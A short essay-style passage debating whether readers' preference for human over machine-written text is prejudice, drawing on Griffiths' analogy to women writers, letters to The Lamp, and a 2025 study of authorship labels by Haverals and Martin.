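Griffiths thinks it is prejudice to judge writing by the kind of thing that produced it. The Brontë sisters and George Eliot published under men's names because readers would otherwise have condescended to their books. Critics once claimed that women lacked the attention, imagination and learning that literature requires, until the range and quality of what women wrote made the claim look desperate. Griffiths argues that anyone who calls machine writing worthless in advance must say what is wrong with it. If the objection is that machines don't think while they write, he replies that most fluent human writing has the same fault. If the objection is only that machines aren't alive, he compares it to phrenology, whose followers denied that people with certain skulls could compose music even when they appeared to be doing it.

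Brandon Taylor replies in a letter to The Lamp that the comparison hides an important difference. The Brontës had inner lives that readers refused to recognise, and Taylor holds that a model has none. He adds that human fluency may look effortless but comes from years of experience, just as long and violent erosion cuts a deep, smooth river channel.

Taylor's assumption about models is still disputed, but he has found a real weakness in the analogy. The critics of women's writing made a claim about what women could write, so good books by women refuted it. The claim that a model doesn't care about honesty is about the model itself, so no story it writes could refute it. But Griffiths is right that this claim has no bearing on whether the story is good.

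Joshua Dill, another correspondent, makes a more modest case in The Lamp's *Correspondence*. He has small children and an unread copy of Dante's *Purgatorio*, and he wants to meet the person behind a book. Griffiths agrees that this is a reasonable way to choose what to read. He objects only to any theory that a whole class of writers can produce nothing worth reading.

Whether a preference for human writing is a prejudice therefore depends on what the reader is judging. In *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025), Wouter Haverals and Meredith Martin asked 556 people and a panel of language models which of two texts better captured a given style. They sometimes swapped the authorship labels, and this changed the answers. That looks like prejudice, because a text captures a style equally well whoever wrote it. The models showed the bias too, which suggests that it can be learned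 from human writing, since it is hard to see what a model would gain from encountering a human author.

The preference for human empathy is easier to defend. Much of the worth of a message like "I'm so sorry, I've been thinking about you all day" comes from its being true, and if a model wrote it, it is probably false. So it makes sense that labels mattered most for the replies that expressed caring. A label can also give readers a fair reason to change how much credit they give the writer. Cross cites the philosopher Denis Dutton, who held that a forgery misrepresents what its maker achieved. A reader who admired a story because they thought it took ten years to write may reasonably admire it less on learning that it was generated in ten seconds.

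Authenticity falls between these cases because it can mean two things. A model's story is less authentic if readers mean that a story comes from someone's experience, but the label shouldn't matter if they mean that the characters are believable. The participants who judged a person writing with AI just as harshly may have combined the two meanings, because that person could have had both the experience and the intentions that readers wanted.

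An authorship label should give readers less reason to change their judgement of what a text favours than to change how much they trust it. Readers who are told that a model wrote the shopkeeper story may trust it less or feel less close to its writer, but they have no reason to conclude that it no longer favours honesty. Satire is an exception. Haverals and Martin cite research in which people understood satirical stories better when they knew what the author intended, so a label that names a known satirist helps readers tell which side a story takes. Researchers could test this by giving people the shopkeeper story under different labels and asking only whether it presents returning the note as admirable or foolish.
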